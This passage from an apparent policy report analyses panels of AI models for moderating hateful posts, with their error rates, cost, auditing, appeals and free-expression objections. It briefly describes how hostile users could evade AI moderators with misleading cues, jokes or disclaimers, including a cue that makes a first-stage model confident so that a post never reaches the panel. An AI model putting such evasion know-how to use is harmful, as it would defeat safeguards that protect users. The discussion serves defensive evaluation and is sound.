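A panel combines the verdicts of several models. Suppose three models each miss 20% of hateful posts. The table shows how many the panel would miss, depending on how much the models' misses overlap and how many models must flag a post.

| Overlap between the models' misses | Missed if two models must flag | Missed if one flag is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 10.4% | 0.8% |
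| Half come from a weakness all three share | 13.1% | 10.1% |
| Complete | 20% | 20% |

If a shared weakness makes all three models miss the same 10% of hateful posts, no voting rule can bring the panel's miss rate below 10%. Requiring only one flag also increases over-flagging. If each model wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts and the errors are independent, the panel wrongly flags 27% of them. Requiring two flags lowers this to 2.8%.

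Models that err in different directions may also fail to make a useful panel. In *Safety-Flag*'s benchmark of ethical judgements, Llama-3.1-8B flagged every item, while Qwen2.5-7B missed 47% of the items it should have flagged. A panel that needed only one flag would flag everything, as Llama did, and a panel that needed both would flag only what Qwen flagged, so neither would be better than a single model. A good panel needs models that recognise different harmful posts, and choosing them requires comparing their errors post by post.

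Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, which come from different companies, usually gave the same verdict and cited similar rules when they agreed. That doesn't prove that their mistakes overlap, because two accurate models would also agree. Gemma sometimes labelled a post rude that Qwen labelled safe, and in those cases Qwen tended to cite an exemption. A platform could send such posts to a person for review.

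A panel made by giving one model several political personas, like those of Civelli and colleagues, would cost less to set up. It might correct a partisan leaning, but it would do little about an unfamiliar code word or a hidden image, because every persona would have the same gaps in knowledge. Even the panels of different models described earlier brought only partial improvements.

A hostile user would have to find a cue that misleads enough of a panel's models, which is harder than misleading one. How much harder depends on how similarly the models were trained. But panels are expensive. At the prices Majumdar and colleagues paid, judging a post with both Gemini and GPT under the full rules costs about 3 cents, or $28 million for a billion posts. A platform could send the panel only the posts that a first model was unsure about, but a cue that made that model confident would keep a post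 from reaching the panel.

### Audits and appeals

None of these defences is reliable enough to run unchecked. Within days of Meta announcing its plans in March, the Oversight Board's four co-chairs called for independent oversight and regular audits of how the models perform in practice (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). They also urged Meta to publish the results of its tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), including results for different cultures and conflict zones.

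CyberWell (2026) proposed regular reports on error rates and appeals, and human review of complex posts, especially after violent incidents. It also wants companies to test their moderation on dialects, slang and irony, and to work with outside experts. CyberWell could benefit from companies hiring outside experts, since it develops datasets and evaluation tools. In its comment to the Board, it warns that jokes and disclaimers can make harmful content look benign, a weakness that an overall error rate wouldn't show.

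To find a value-induced blind spot, auditors would need miss rates for matched posts with and without each cue. Random samples of real posts are a poor way to measure these rates. If one post in 1,000 is hateful and 5% of hateful posts carry a particular cue, a random sample of 100,000 posts contains only about five hateful posts with that cue. Auditors could learn far more by privately testing the moderator on 500 matched pairs, along with harmless posts that carry the same cue. They would still need random samples to discover cues that nobody had thought to test.

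Appeals provide a different kind of evidence but, as with the Oversight Board's cases, appeals from users whose posts a platform has removed can reveal only over-flagging. In its March announcement, Meta gives appeals against disabled accounts as an example of what people will decide, but it doesn't promise the same for appeals about single posts. If the same model decided those appeals, it could repeat its mistake.

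### Objections from free-expression advocates

All these defences leave some posts in doubt, and the platform has to decide what to do with them. In a case about a post on immigrants and sexual crimes in Germany, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta stop giving unclear content the benefit of the doubt. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the recommendation and argued that the Board had chosen the most hostile interpretation of a post that could also be read as criticism of migration policy.

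The dispute predates Meta's new system, but the effects would be much larger if software made the same choice for every doubtful post. In the counterfactual example, treating all 300 disputed posts as violations would remove 252 harmless posts along with the 48 hateful ones. Leaving all 300 up until a person reviewed them would protect the harmless posts but keep the hateful ones visible in the meantime. As Meta reduces human review, more posts could depend on the software's default alone.

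A second objection, which Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model able to enforce any policy would also help a government that wanted to suppress dissent. They cite a finding that laws in at least 21 countries require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured political, social or religious speech. As a safeguard, they suggest a licence that forbids mass surveillance, though they concede that it would be difficult to enforce.
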